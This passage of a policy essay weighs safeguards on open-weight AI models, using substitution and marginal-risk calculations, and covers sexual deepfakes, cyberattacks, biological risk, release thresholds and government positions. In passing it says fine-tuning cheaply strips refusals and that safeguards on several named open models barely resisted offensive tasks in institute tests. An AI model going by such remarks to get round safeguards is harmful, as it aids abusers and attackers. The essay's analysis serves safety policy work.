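The 30% is about the share of uncensored text repositories that Qwen and Llama each have. The table keeps the effect at 50% and varies the substitution and the number of families covered:

| Families covered | Reach | No substitution | 50% substitution | 90% substitution |
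|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen or Llama alone | 30% | 15% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama, Gemma and Mistral | 49% | 24.5% | 12.3% | 2.5% |
| All four | 79% | 39.5% | 19.8% | 4.0% |

These values are illustrative. They are calculated as if a family's share of repositories equaled its share of misuse and as if safeguards covered every model in the family, which would take years to achieve. A 50% effect is also generous for text models, because fine-tuning removes their refusals cheaply.

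Better safeguards add little when substitution is high. With 90% substitution, a perfect safeguard in one family would reduce misuse by only 3%. Covering more developers can help more because it also leaves abusers fewer alternatives. If the three Western families had safeguards and Qwen had none, most abusers could switch to Qwen, and the reduction might be nearer 2.5% than 12.3%. If Qwen then joined and substitution fell to 50%, the reduction would be 19.8%, about eight times as large, although Qwen supplies only 30% of the repositories. One large developer that refuses to take part can therefore undo much of what the others achieve.

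### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, existing open models and ordinary tools such as search engines.

Marginal risk and substitution are closely related. If nine in ten people who misuse a new model would otherwise have misused an old one, the release adds few new abusers, and withholding it would stop few. But the new model may also let each of them do more harm:

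added harm = N × (h_new − s × h_old)

N is the number of people who misuse the new model, s is the share of them who would otherwise have used the old one, and h_new and h_old are the average harm each person does with each model. If N is 1,000, s is 90% and people do an average of one unit of harm each with either model, the release adds 100 units. If the average with the new model is 1.5 units, the release adds 600.

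The percentages in the table therefore understate the benefit of a safeguard when the alternative is a worse tool. The understatement can be large for sexual deepfakes, because the newest tools no longer need an adapter trained on the victim. It is close to zero when two equally capable models come out a month apart.

A low marginal risk is a reason not to single out one release for restriction, but small increases in risk can still add up to a large total.

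### Whether safeguards are futile once one model is public

Kamachee and colleagues respond to the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument by saying that extra effort deters many people, even if it doesn't stop a determined person. They compare deepfake models to pirated films and music, which anyone can still find. They cite Smith (2023), who found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%.

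The comparison with piracy supports action by hosts and search engines better than it supports duties on developers. Removing a link makes an existing copy harder to find, but adding a safeguard to a new model doesn't make older models harder to find. The cases also differ because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while there is no legal version of a sexual deepfake of a classmate. Some users who couldn't find a tool would presumably give up and others would look for another illegal one, but the piracy figures can't show how many would do each.

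Kamachee and colleagues also point out that many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. That makes friction more promising, but its effect depends on where it is applied. A teenager typically uses an app or website whose operator chose and set up the model. A safeguard in the weights has to stop that operator, who may earn money from the service and has good reason to work around the safeguard. Blocking the app or website affects the teenager directly.

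Their point that the first widely available models shape later tools and habits is mainly a reason to act early. Once a community has formed around an unsafeguarded model, its habits work against the safer models that come later. The chance to act early passed in 2022 for image models, and it may have passed for video models by late 2025, when Wan was already dominant. It is still open for kinds of model that don't yet have a strong open-weight version.

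Another reason for optimism is that old models fall behind as newer ones improve. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on cyberattacks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. At that pace, an attacker who could get only last year's open-weight models would be well behind the defenders. But this advantage lasts only until somebody releases a new model without effective safeguards, and the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro offered almost no resistance in AISI's tests.

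The futility argument is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it is often right about a developer who acts alone after a close substitute is public.

### Different harms, different substitution

Even a small reduction in NCII is worthwhile because each image prevented spares someone. Cui and colleagues found about 24,000 sexual fakes on one board in 41 days, so a 7.5% cut there would have meant about 1,800 fewer. People acting on impulse are probably much less likely to find a substitute than regular members of such boards.

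Cybercriminals have more reason to persist, and they can choose among several suppliers. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who use closed models risk revealing their methods and targets to the companies that run them, and that GLM-5.2 removed this deterrent. If so, a closed model is a poor substitute for an open one, and releasing an open model can add risk even when a stronger closed model exists. But other open-weight models can substitute well for GLM-5.2. The Decoder reported that the British and American testing institutes found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive tasks and that its safeguards didn't block those tasks.

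Price is unlikely to stop anyone from switching models. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, however, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. A safeguard in one open-weight model would therefore do little against cybercrime, but delaying the release of all the leading ones could give defenders time to fix flaws.

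Mass-casualty attacks are different again, because one success could outweigh everything else. If attackers succeed independently and the expected number of successful attacks is λ, the chance of at least one is:

P = 1 − e^(−λ)

When λ is 0.01, cutting it by 15% lowers the chance of an attack from about 1.0% to 0.85%. When λ is 3, the same cut only lowers the chance from 95% to 92%. So a partial reduction is quite valuable while such attacks are very unlikely and nearly worthless once many people can carry them out.

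The averages in the formula can also mislead here. A safeguard might stop 80% of the people who try to misuse a model for biology but none of the few with the training to carry out an attack. Its average effect would be large, but the danger would hardly change. The relevant effect and substitution are those for the most capable people who want to do harm. The first open-weight model to give real help with a biological weapon may also have no close substitutes at first, so withholding it could prevent far more harm than withholding the tenth such model.

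### Safeguards and tests before release

In a July 2026 statement of Anthropic's position on open-weight models, chief executive Dario Amodei opposed banning them as a category. He proposed mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The industry proposals he praised would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Amodei also thinks a US ban on Chinese models would do little for security, because the American businesses that would obey it are not the main source of attacks.

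Such a rule would suit the risk of catastrophic misuse, but it would miss the area where lineages are most concentrated. An image or video generator can be the main tool for sexual deepfakes with no ability in biology or hacking. For these models, Kamachee and colleagues propose data filtering, unlearning and tests of what harmful fine-tuning can achieve. They cite an unlearning method by Abdalla and colleagues (2025) that made image models resist up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content, although such figures tend to be lower when outsiders run the tests.

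Arkansas has already put a duty of this kind on developers. Under a law passed in April 2025, the state's attorney general can sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make deepfakes, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards against them. Because the safeguards only have to be reasonable, a developer could defend itself even if someone who modified the model eventually defeated them.

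### Thresholds for withholding weights

With a capability threshold, developers can release most models freely and hold back only those above a set level. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy partly takes this approach, with thresholds set relative to rival models. Relative thresholds avoid restricting models that add nothing new, but fixed thresholds are better suited to catastrophic risks.

Z.ai briefly took a version of this approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company had trained the model specifically to find security flaws and at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence after two weeks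 of safety evaluation.

Two weeks is long enough to run tests but short for fixing the flaws that such a model can find. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. If an open-weight model has nearly caught up with closed ones, its developer would have to wait months before releasing it to give defenders as much time as they had before earlier releases.

### Duties on hosts and repackagers

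Hosts and repackagers can act on models that are already public, which duties on future releases can't cover. Kamachee and colleagues argue that hosts amplify harm if they don't look for abusive models and remove them. Requiring hosts to do so would also avoid part of the jurisdiction problem, because an American or European host can delist a derivative of a Chinese model without the developer's help.

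It would suit narrow, recognisable models, such as adapters of named people, better than general-purpose uncensored text models. Requirements to keep parentage and licence information, match known files and respond quickly to reports would burden legitimate users much less than a ban on all uncensored models.

### Monitoring without restriction

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that there wasn't enough evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government gather evidence, compare it with set thresholds and keep the ability to act.

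That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, and governments have since built some of the monitoring it called for. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at release, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. But a test that begins after release can only warn people, because monitoring can prevent harm from a particular open-weight model only while the developer still has sole control of the weights.

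### The case for open release

The fullest recent defence of releasing open weights is an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August. The signatories argue that open weights let businesses use AI without paying the highest prices, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also argue that a few closed models would be single points of failure and that defenders need tools as strong as the attackers'. They accept that nobody can recall open weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

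Open weights have real benefits. AISI warns about open models' cyber abilities, but it also says that some of its own safety research needs access to weights. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

The claim that openness helps defenders more than attackers is weaker as a general rule. It is plausible in software security, where a defender can find a flaw and fix it for everyone. In its statement, Anthropic disputes the claim for biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. The claim also doesn't fit non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), since the victim of a deepfake gains nothing from having the same model.

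The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Sexual deepfakes meet that standard, so a company could sign the letter and still support safeguards for image models. The letter doesn't propose any such safeguards, although its signatories include organisations at important points in the lineages, such as Meta, Google, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Ollama and Unsloth.

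Commercial interests affect both sides. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells the processors that people need to run open ones. OpenAI does not clearly belong to either side. It signed the letter, and Fortune reported that its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists in July that "having more models is a good thing". But in August, after GLM-5.3 appeared, he publicly warned about open-weight models with advanced cyber skills.

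### Where governments stand

The US government has broadly favoured open models. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists support for open-source AI as one of the aims of the Trump administration's plan. In August 2026 the White House showed companies a framework for voluntary government testing of models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the framework covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, but that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jumped. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry they were considering adding open-weight models.

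The exemption makes sense if American open-weight models are less capable than the closed ones. But it means that the government reviews only the models a company can still withdraw. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that by mid-October the framework was still unpublished and it was unclear which models it covered.

Washington had not banned Chinese open-weight models by then either, though it was restricting them through measures such as limits on government purchasing (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The software industry evidently still sees a risk of wider restrictions. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

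In EU law, the new ban on systems for sexual deepfakes comes closest to the argument from concentration, because it can hold the developer of a popular base model responsible for what ordinary users easily do with it.

China's government has promoted open models while acknowledging some of their risks. Its July 2025 *Global AI Governance Action Plan* called for international open-source communities. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published that September, warned that flaws in an open model can spread to models built on it.

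The International AI Safety Report doesn't endorse any policy. In its November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones and that the techniques for reducing their risks were immature. They also reported that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

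A duty covering both American and Chinese developers would reduce substitution far more than one covering either group alone. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. Hedlin argues that the United States would be more credible in such talks if it had leading open-weight models, since it would then be proposing limits on its own companies as well as China's. He suggests that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety.

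A strong and safer American model could attract many people who modify models. People looking for a model to abuse would have less reason to switch to it, but fewer casual users would start from a base model without safeguards.
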